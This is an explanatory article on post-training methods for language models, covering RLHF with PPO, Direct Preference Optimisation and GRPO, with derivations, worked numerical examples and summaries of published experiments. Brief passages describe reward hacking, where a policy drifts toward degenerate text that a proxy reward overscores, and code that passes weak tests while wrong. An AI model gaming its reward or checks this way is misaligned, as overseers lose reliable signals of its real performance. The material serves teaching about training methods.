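# Why developers use Direct Preference Optimisation and Group Relative Policy Optimisation: cost, simplicity and safety

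## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) are two methods of training a large language model after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Both are based on an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). DPO removes RLHF's separate reward model and the generation of text during training, while GRPO removes a network called the critic.

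Pretraining gives a model wide knowledge but doesn't train it to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with "What is the capital of Germany?", extending a list of questions instead of answering. RLHF corrects this by having people compare answers. It suits tasks where a good answer is hard to specify in advance but fairly easy to recognise. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on summarising text. The most widely copied version is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built on GPT-3 and published in March 2022.

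### The InstructGPT pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-stage training process. A team of about 40 contractors provided the human input.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The training prompts, about 13,000 in total, came from the contractors and OpenAI's customers. The resulting model replies to requests, but learning by imitation limits how good its replies can be.

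The second stage collects preferences. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine answers from the models. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, one marked as better), so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the judgements were noisy, and most comparisons went to only one person to save money.

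To turn noisy choices into a score, the researchers used a formula that goes back to the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden strength r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends on the gap between the two strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers of equal strength each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one gives the stronger answer a 73% chance, and a gap of two gives it 88%. The reward model is a language model whose last layer the researchers replaced with one that outputs a single number, an estimate of the answer's strength r. Training minimises −log σ( r(x, better answer) − r(x, worse answer) ) over all the pairs, which raises the score of the answer the contractors preferred relative to the other. Because the formula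 uses only the gap between scores, adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so the researchers shifted the scores to make the contractors' own written answers average zero.

Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some contractors' choices and tested them on others'. The models predicted the new contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they had learned from. The contractors agreed with one another at a similar rate. A reward model's score is therefore a proxy for human judgement, and its ranking differs from a given person's in roughly three comparisons out of ten.

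The third stage trains the language model against this proxy. The model in training is called the policy. It receives a prompt from a set of about 31,000 that carry no human labels and writes a complete answer, known as a rollout. The reward model scores the answer, and the algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimisation) adjusts the policy's weights. Training of this kind is online, because the policy learns from answers it has just produced; offline training works from a fixed dataset. The quantity to maximise, averaged over the policy's own answers, is

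r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, and the second term is the KL penalty. Without this penalty, the policy drifts towards answers that the proxy scores too highly. This failure is known as reward hacking, and in *Lecture 3* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert describes degenerate or repetitive text that earns high scores. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, and InstructGPT used a value of 0.02.

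The method gained its reputation from InstructGPT's results. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, and at equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Training lowered performance on several public benchmarks, a loss that the researchers called an "alignment tax", but they recovered most of it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the third stage. Training the full 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second). That was under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3, but about twelve times the 4.9 used for supervised fine-tuning alone.

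The safety record was mixed. OpenAI's alignment team did the work and presented it as alignment research, but the contractors who ranked training answers were told to put helpfulness to the user first. The finished model mostly did what users asked, even where that could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 of the same size. RLHF strengthens whatever the rankings favour, so a model's safety depends far more on the data than on the algorithm's name.

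### What PPO does with a score

A reward model gives one score to a whole answer, which may contain hundreds of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. PPO has to determine how much to raise or lower the probability of each token. The size and direction of each change depend on the advantage, which is how much better the answer, or a token in it, did than expected. Raw scores are a poor guide because a mediocre answer to an easy prompt can score higher than a good answer to a hard one. Subtracting an expected score removes much of this noise without changing the average direction of learning.

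In PPO the expected score comes from the critic, also called a value model. At every token, this second large network predicts the reward still to come from the prompt and the answer so far. A rise in the prediction after a token suggests that the token was a good one.

Developers usually adjust how much they rely on those predictions with generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) set out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Let V be the critic's prediction. The surprise at a token is the reward received there, plus V after the token, minus V before it. The advantage of a token is its own surprise plus λ times the next one, λ² times the one after that, and so on to the end of the answer. (The general formula also discounts distant rewards, but InstructGPT applied no discount.) When λ is 0, only the immediate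 surprise counts, so the estimate is steady but includes any error in the critic's predictions. When λ is 1, the critic's later predictions cancel out, leaving the reward the answer went on to earn minus the critic's prediction before the token. This estimate is noisy but has no systematic error, however bad the critic is. Schulman and colleagues considered systematic error worse than noise, because more data averages out noise but doesn't remove bias. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common value of λ for language models.

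When this value is exactly 1, the critic serves only as a baseline, so at a value this close to 1 it probably does little else. Other ways of getting a baseline take less compute than training another large network. GRPO uses the average score of several answers to the same prompt as its baseline.

PPO's other distinctive part is clipping. The policy writes a batch of answers and the algorithm then makes several updates from it, so that after the first update the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the text. Large steps on stale data can wreck it. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy wrote it, and maximises

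min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where A is the advantage and ε is usually 0.2. If A is positive, the token keeps gaining probability until it is 20% likelier than before, and then the push stops. If A is negative, the push stops once the token is 20% less likely. A token that has moved in the wrong direction still gets the full correction.

The original evidence for clipping is strong, but it comes from tiny networks trained from scratch to control simulated robots. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) compared several variants on seven of these tasks, on a scale where 0 was a random policy and 1 the best result. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best variant with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and the variant with neither averaged −0.39, worse than random. A language model starts out competent, and the KL penalty already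 limits how far it drifts from that starting point. Lambert adds that many developers now make only one update per batch, so ρ stays at 1 and clipping has no effect. Practice varies, though. The Tülu 3 training recipe made four PPO passes over each batch for its smaller models and only one for its largest, to keep that run stable.

### One prompt through one PPO step

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the policy writes three tokens, "It", "is" and "Paris". The numbers that follow are invented, apart from the settings.

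1. The reward model reads the finished answer and gives it 1.0.
2. The reference model reads the same tokens. It agrees with the policy on the first two, but gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25 where the policy gave 0.5. The logarithm of that ratio is 0.69, and β of 0.02 turns it into a penalty of 0.014. PPO adds the reward model's score at the last token, so the rewards for the three tokens are 0, 0 and 0.986.
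3. The critic had predicted 0.4 before the first token, 0.5 before the second and 0.6 before the third. The surprises are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.386.
4. With λ at 0.95 the advantages come to about 0.54, 0.47 and 0.39. With λ at 0 the first two would have been only 0.1 each, because nearly all the good news arrived at the end.
5. All three advantages are positive, so the update makes all three tokens likelier. If later updates on the same batch lift "Paris" above 0.6, clipping halts any further push from this answer.
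6. The critic gets an update too. It predicted 0.4 at the start and the answer earned 0.986, so training moves its prediction up.

In practice this happens for hundreds of answers at once (512 per batch in InstructGPT), with four networks at work.

| Network | What it does | During PPO | Parameters in the largest InstructGPT run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Trained | 175 billion |
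| Reference model | Gives the probabilities for the KL penalty | Frozen | 175 billion |
| Reward model | Scores the finished answer | Frozen | 6 billion |
| Critic | Predicts the reward still to come | Trained | 6 billion |

Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same book, that PPO adds the critic, and that simpler reinforcement learning algorithms use only the other three. The last column of the table shows that the extra networks were a burden from the beginning. Ouyang and colleagues considered using a reward model and critic of 175 billion parameters but decided against it, partly because this would have greatly increased the computing needed and partly because training at that size was less stable. The critic started as a copy of the reward model, so instability in one carried over to the other.

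### The signal and the algorithm

A developer has to choose where the learning signal comes from and which algorithm uses it to update the model's weights. Discussions of DPO and GRPO often conflate these two separate decisions.

In InstructGPT, the training signal came from people, through the reward model. A language model can replace the people and judge which answer is better. Training can also use a verifiable reward, which needs no judge because the score comes from an automatic check, typically 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Lambert gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, where a short program extracts the final answer and compares it with 77. In his coding example, the reward depends on whether the model's program passes a set of tests. Such checks work for mathematics and code, but they don't help decide whether an explanation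 is clear or a refusal is tactful.

PPO and GRPO both accept any of these signals. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used PPO, including its critic, to train on verifiable rewards. Its developers, including Lambert, coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO and used it to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, whose last training stage combined verifiable rewards with reward models. Switching from PPO to GRPO therefore changes only the algorithm. DPO changes more, because it merges the reward model into the policy. It replaces the reward model's score with the policy's own probabilities, measured against the reference model's, and trains the policy to fit preference pairs. Those pairs can still come from people, an AI judge or an automatic check.

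The distinction matters for assigning credit. When a model trained with GRPO on verifiable rewards gets better at mathematics than one trained with PPO on human preferences, the reward may deserve more of the praise than the algorithm. Savings can be misattributed in the same way. Lambert observes that developers who use verifiable rewards often weaken the KL penalty or remove it, on the ground that a correct answer leaves less to exploit, and some then discard the reference model and save its memory. That saving comes from the signal, and PPO could have it as well. (The reasoning is only as good as the check. A program can pass a weak set of tests and still be wrong.)

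Developers may have wanted these removals to save memory and computing time, or to avoid an algorithm with many components. Safety is a less obvious possible reason, and it is hard to separate from cost. Ouyang and colleagues argued in 2022 that developers may pass over an alignment technique if it reduces performance too much, and the same could be true if it takes too much money or engineering effort. If so, a cheaper method might make models safer because more developers would use it, whether or not they chose it for safety.

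## How DPO removes the reward model and the sampling loop

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can train the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model or PPO.

*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* describes RLHF as complex and often unstable, and criticises the amount of computation needed to train several language models and sample from one of them throughout training. The introduction mentions building AI systems that are "safe, performant, and controllable", but as a reason to shape a model's behaviour at all, which RLHF already did. The paper doesn't give safety as a reason for replacing PPO.

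### From the RLHF objective to a classification loss

The derivation starts from the quantity that RLHF maximises, the reward minus β times log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). For any reward r, the policy that maximises its average has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over every possible answer, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

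The proof starts by dividing the objective by β and flipping its sign, which turns the problem into minimising the average of log( π / π_ref ) − r/β. Since r/β equals log exp( r/β ), it can move inside the logarithm, and the average becomes the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so the best policy is the one that minimises the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

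Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β at 1, the formula multiplies the first probability by 2.72 and the second by 1. Dividing both results by Z(x), which is 1.86, gives the best policy's probabilities, 0.73 and 0.27. With β at 0.1, the first answer's probability rises above 0.9999.

Researchers already knew this formula but had trouble using it, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

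r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

In the two-answer example with β at 1, the log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62. Adding log Z(x), which is 0.62, to each recovers the rewards of 1 and 0.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards. Both answers in a preference pair belong to the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) is the same for each and cancels. The probability that a judge prefers the better answer y_w to the worse answer y_l then depends only on quantities that a computer can easily calculate. Putting the policy in training in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

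−log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

This is the loss that InstructGPT's developers used to train their reward model, with β times the policy's log-ratio in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward. Training becomes the classification problem of predicting which of two answers the judge preferred. Lambert remarks that people often think DPO has no reward model, when in fact it trains one inside the policy.

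The substitution loses no generality. Two reward functions produce the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Rafailov and colleagues proved that each set of reward functions related in this way contains exactly one that has the form of an implicit reward, as long as the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability.

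The DPO paper also links PPO's instability to the normalising term, β · log Z(x). This term is the natural baseline in the RLHF objective, and a critic that estimates it can be difficult to train. DPO needs no baseline because the term cancels out of its loss.

### The gradient and a worked example

Each training step moves the policy's weights in the direction

β · σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

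where r̂ is the implicit reward and ∇log π is the change in the weights that most increases an answer's log-probability. The part in square brackets pushes the better answer up and the worse one down. The σ factor sets the weight of the pair, and it equals the probability that the policy currently assigns to the wrong ordering. Pairs that the policy gets badly wrong therefore count for more than pairs it has already learned. (The appendix of the paper swaps the two rewards in this factor by mistake; the main text has them the right way round.)

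The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one without the weight. A model trained this way to summarise text produced long strings of the word "when".

Suppose β is 0.1, the paper's default. Partway through training, the policy gives the better answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it, which is a log-ratio of 2. It gives the worse answer about 0.37 times the reference probability, which is a log-ratio of −1. The implicit rewards are therefore 0.2 and −0.1, and the margin is 0.3. The policy's preference probability is σ(0.3), or about 0.574. The loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.554, and the weight is 1 − 0.574, or about 0.426.

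| Situation | β | Log-ratio, better answer | Log-ratio, worse answer | Margin | Preference probability | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| Worked example | 0.1 | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| Same log-ratios, larger β | 0.5 | +2 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 | 0.182 |
| Log-ratios the wrong way round | 0.1 | −1 | +2 | −0.3 | 0.426 | 0.854 | 0.574 |

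At the start, the policy and the reference model are the same network, so every log-ratio is zero. By the second row, the odds have moved twentyfold in favour of the better answer, but the weight has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.426. With β at 0.1, the weight would drop to 0.05 only when the gap between the log-ratios reached about 29. Because an answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, an average shift of 0.07 per token is enough to produce that gap between two answers of 200 tokens each. The third row shows how β limits the drift in DPO, since a larger β makes the weight fall after a smaller change in the log-ratios.

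### What a developer still needs

A developer who switches from PPO to DPO no longer trains a reward model or a critic, or generates text during training. DPO also doesn't need advantage estimation or clipping. The loss function in the DPO paper's appendix is fewer than ten lines of code.

DPO still needs preference pairs, which people or a model must judge, and developers still have to choose β. Ideally, the answers in the pairs come from the same fine-tuned model that DPO then trains. Developers often prefer to reuse a public dataset of answers from another model. If they can't obtain that model, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning their own on the preferred answers, so that its answers resemble those in the dataset before DPO begins. DPO also needs the reference model, but it doesn't have to stay in memory. Lambert points out that because the answers are fixed, a developer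 can compute the reference probabilities once and store them.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO and several simpler methods on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

In the first task, GPT-2-large had to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier replaced human judges in labelling the training pairs and scoring the results, so the true reward was known exactly. The researchers made 22 training runs with different methods and settings, and plotted each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model. This is good evidence that DPO can solve the RLHF objective efficiently, although the task was easy and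 the texts were short.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. GPT-4 judged each summary against one written by a person. At a sampling temperature of 0, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's won about 57%. Higher temperatures make the choice of each token more random. They made PPO's results much worse, sometimes as poor as the original GPT-J's, while DPO's declined less. When human volunteers compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO in 58% of 272 judgements. The volunteers agreed with one another on 65% of these comparisons and with GPT-4 on 67% to 70%, depending on GPT-4's instructions, which suggests that GPT-4 was about as good a judge as another person. On news articles, which neither model had seen in training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

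The third task, answering a single message from a user, is closest to what a chat assistant does, but here the comparison with PPO is weakest. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 helpful and harmless dialogues. They used GPT-4 to compare the model's answers with the ones people had preferred in the dataset. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred answers. It matched or beat best-of-128, a method that needs much more computation because it samples 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The researchers used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO because they couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the base Pythia model.

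The paper showed that DPO could compete with PPO on small models, but the DPO researchers had set up the PPO runs themselves. Later studies with more carefully tuned PPO often found that DPO performed slightly worse.

### Where the equivalence with RLHF ends

The algebra shows that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy, but not that training on a fixed dataset will find it. The derivation specifies the reward of every answer the model could write, while a dataset contains only a few answers to each prompt.

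Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, built a counterexample with three possible answers, of which the reference model produces only the first two. Those two therefore make up the whole dataset. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose the policy learns the rewards of both answers almost perfectly but puts each 0.01 too low. With β at 0.1, each answer then gets about 90.5% of the probability it should have, because exp(−0.01/0.1) is 0.905. The missing 9.5% goes to the third answer, which nobody has ever judged and which could be terrible. The loss is unaffected, since it depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios and both fell by the same amount. (For the same reason, the probability of a preferred answer can fall during DPO training, with consequences for safety.)

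RLHF guards against this leak by measuring the KL penalty on answers the policy has just written, so the third answer incurs a heavy penalty as soon as it appears. DPO limits the drift only on answers in the dataset. Song and colleagues proved that DPO is guaranteed to approach the best policy only if the data cover every answer any policy might give. Online RLHF needs the data to cover only answers from policies fairly close to the reference model, as long as the reward model's scores stay within bounds. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview, uses this result to explain why PPO has done better than DPO when the preference data lack variety.

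To test the diagnosis, Song and colleagues kept the DPO loss but had the policy write extra answers during training, which they left unlabelled and used only to measure the KL divergence. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this reduced the divergence from about 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 50.5%. The greater divergence under ordinary DPO had therefore not improved the summaries.

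Good coverage may not be enough either. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO has unlimited preference data and finds the exact minimum of its loss, yet ends up with a lower expected reward than the model it started from. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have improved on that starting point. DPO fails here because its derivation allows the policy to be any probability distribution, while a real network can represent only some of them. The result is an approximation to the policy the derivation calls for, and that approximation depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. Song and colleagues' guarantee avoids the problem by assuming that the policy has already learned the rewards accurately on the dataset.

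Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, also object that the equivalence breaks down when the reference model gives the worse answer a much higher probability. If β is 0.1 and the better answer's reward is higher by 1, the best policy shifts the gap in log-probability by 10 towards the better answer. If the worse answer's log-probability was 12 higher under the reference model, it is still 2 higher under the best policy. This looks more like a weakness that the two methods share, because Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF's best policy would also make the worse answer more probable here, and the algebra holds whichever answer that policy makes more probable. They are right to warn, though, that a falling DPO loss shows that the policy has improved on the reference model, but the policy may still give the worse answer a higher probability.

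### Iterative and online DPO

The usual fix is to sample some of the training data from the policy again. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish two mismatches that this addresses. If another model generated the dataset, the data differ from the policy's own answers from the start. Even if the policy generated the dataset, its answers change during training while the dataset stays the same.

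In each round of iterative DPO, the current policy writes new answers, a judge marks the better ones, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, tested it on a 3-billion-parameter model, using a large reward model in place of a human judge. Ordinary DPO had about 77,000 labelled pairs from the start, while the iterative version started with 25,000 and collected the other 52,000 over three rounds. GPT-4 then compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts, and the iterative version won 42, lost 13 and tied 45. Its answers were only a little longer on average, so a bias towards long answers probably explains little of the difference.

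Online DPO takes this furthest by generating new pairs at every training step. In Guo and colleagues' version, the policy generates two answers to a prompt, a larger language model picks the better one, and the policy is trained on the pair with the DPO loss. Human raters preferred the result to offline DPO by 64% to 8% on summarisation, 59% to 20% on helpfulness and 60% to 4% on harmlessness, with ties making up the remainder. These margins are large, but fresh data may not explain all of the difference, because the offline version was trained on human labels and the online version on the larger model's judgements.

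Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) separate the two in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same source of labels throughout and varied only how often they copied the policy's latest weights to the model that generates the answers. For mathematics, an automatic check marked answers right or wrong, and each pair contained one of each. For general instructions, a reward model scored the answers, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair.

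| Training | Accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions with GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO, new weights every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Even the offline run used answers from the starting model, so the only mismatch was the one that grew as training changed the model and the answers stayed fixed. That mismatch lowered scores by about five points in mathematics and thirty on general instructions.

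Online variants of DPO lose some of its savings because they have to generate text during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of them, and nearly all need a reward model, another language model or the policy itself to judge the new answers. But they still don't need a critic, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) places online DPO between DPO and PPO in complexity. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, updating the model that writes the answers only once every 100 steps gave 58.9%, as good as updating it at every step, so a developer can produce the answers in large batches on separate machines.

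## How GRPO removes the critic

Online DPO has no critic, but it still has to turn every judgement into a preference pair. Group Relative Policy Optimisation stays closer to PPO. It mainly changes the baseline, replacing the critic's prediction with the average score of a group of answers. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) while training a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to solve mathematics problems.

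### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping the critic

Shao and colleagues gave two reasons for removing the critic. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because the reward model usually scores only the last token, while the critic has to predict accurately at every token. Near the start of a 500-token solution, the critic must predict how the whole solution will turn out, and it can learn only from one score that arrives hundreds of tokens later.

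The two reasons for removing the critic, its size and the difficulty of training it, don't concern safety. How much the size matters depends on the setup, since a critic can be far smaller than the policy, as in InstructGPT's largest run. Shao and colleagues wrote only that the single reward "may complicate" training the critic, and they didn't measure how inaccurate a critic's predictions were. Lambert considers the difficulty real because researchers haven't established the best way to turn a language model into a critic.

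### The algorithm

For each prompt, the policy writes a group of G answers, which receive the rewards r_1 to r_G. The advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. GRPO then maximises the following quantity, averaged over the answers in the group:

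(1/|y_i|) · Σ_t [ min( ρ·A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i ) − β·D ]

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in the answer, and the sum runs over those tokens. The ratio ρ and the clipping are the same as in PPO. D estimates the KL divergence from the reference model at each token.

Subtracting the mean suits reward models as well as automatic checks. A reward model learns only from the gaps between scores for the same prompt, so the level of those scores is arbitrary, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Shao and colleagues mention this fit with reward models as an advantage of the method.

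GRPO also moves the KL penalty. PPO subtracts it from the reward at each token, so it becomes part of the advantage. GRPO subtracts it in the objective instead, which leaves the advantage as a plain comparison of scores. If q is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, the estimate is

D = q − log q − 1

This is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. In the earlier PPO example, the policy gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gave it 0.25, so q is 0.5 and D is 0.19. With the two probabilities swapped, D would be 0.31, while the log-ratio that PPO uses would be −0.69. Both estimates average to the true KL divergence, but Wolfe's online explainer *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* points out that the log-ratio is noisier and can be negative.

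### One group of eight answers

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the earlier question about the sum of the prime numbers below 20, and two of them pass the automatic check. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0.

1. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25.
2. The correct answers are 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones are 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is the square root of (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8, or 0.433.
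3. Dividing by 0.433 gives each correct answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58.
4. Every token in a correct answer gets +1.73, even if one of its steps was clumsy. Every token in a wrong answer gets −0.58, even if only the last addition was wrong.
5. The update makes the two correct answers likelier and the six wrong ones less likely.

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so when correct answers are rare, each one gets a large positive advantage. The table shows how these values change with the number of correct answers.

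| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, the policy learns nothing about the task from them. Every reward equals the mean, so the formula divides zero by a standard deviation of zero. Programmers avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which makes each advantage exactly zero. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) still uses this version of the formula. For such a group, only the KL term affects the policy, pulling it back towards the reference model.

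Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. Without the division, a group with one correct answer has 44% of the weight of an evenly split group, measured by the sum of the absolute values of the advantages. With the division, it has 66%. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The bias can be useful on very hard problems, where the policy can learn a lot from a single correct answer, but some later versions of GRPO remove the division.

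### The first experiment

Shao and colleagues started from DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, which they had already fine-tuned on 776,000 worked examples. They took about 144,000 questions from the same data, all related to two English benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They sampled 64 answers of up to 1,024 tokens from the policy for each question and set β to 0.04. They made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect.

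The rewards came from a trained reward model. The researchers used automatic checks of whether answers were correct only to build that model's training data.

| Benchmark | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (Chinese) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH (Chinese) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

In 2024 DeepSeekMath was the first open model to pass 50% on MATH, though its scores are now dated. The gains on the Chinese tests are more interesting because the GRPO stage used only English questions, which suggests that the policy had learned something more general than how to answer the two benchmarks it trained on.

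The experiment shows that GRPO improved a model that was already fine-tuned, but not that GRPO matches PPO. Shao and colleagues analyse PPO and DPO in theory, but their experiments compare GRPO only with rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the policy on its own correct answers. They also didn't measure how much memory they saved by dropping the critic. DeepSeek didn't publish a comparison with PPO until the DeepSeek-R1 paper.

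GRPO did better than rejection sampling on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when rejection sampling also used fresh answers from the current policy. Shao and colleagues credit GRPO's ability to penalise bad answers and to vary how strongly each answer changes the model. But GRPO used a reward model, while rejection sampling used only a check for correctness, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the algorithm.

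Shao and colleagues also found that when the 7-billion-parameter model answered each question several times, its most common answer was correct more often after GRPO, but the chance that at least one answer was correct didn't improve. They concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and had probably not improved its fundamental abilities. They suspected that their choice of questions and simple sampling method were partly responsible.

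### What replaces the critic's work

GRPO trains one fewer network than PPO, but it needs several answers to every prompt. PPO can learn from a single answer because its critic, trained on earlier prompts, predicts the expected score. GRPO has no critic, so it estimates the expected score for each prompt only from the scores of that prompt's group of answers.

A small group gives a rough estimate of the policy's success rate. If the true rate on a question is 25%, the average of eight rewards is typically off by about 15 percentage points, and the average of 64 by about 5. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025), which extends the method to reinforcement learning in general, proves that the estimated direction of learning converges to the correct one as the group grows. Larger groups also waste fewer hard questions. At a success rate of 5%, a group of eight contains no correct answer about 66% of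 the time, compared with about 4% for a group of 64.

The extra answers can fit in a batch of the same size. DeepSeek's batches held 1,024 answers, which Wolfe breaks down as 64 answers to each of 16 questions. With one answer per prompt, PPO could have covered 1,024 questions in a batch of that size. A GRPO developer therefore either generates more text, which takes more computation, or uses fewer prompts per update, which reduces variety.

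Removing the critic also makes it harder to credit individual steps. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), a study of GRPO in classical reinforcement learning environments, explains that a learned critic can adapt to each state within an attempt, but a group average can't. Suppose a solution has nine good steps and then a mistake. A good critic's prediction would stay high through the nine steps and fall at the tenth, so the tenth would receive most of the penalty. GRPO penalises all ten equally. These errors tend to cancel over many groups, because good steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, but this takes more samples. The weakness matters more in long tasks, and some developers have since gone back to critics.

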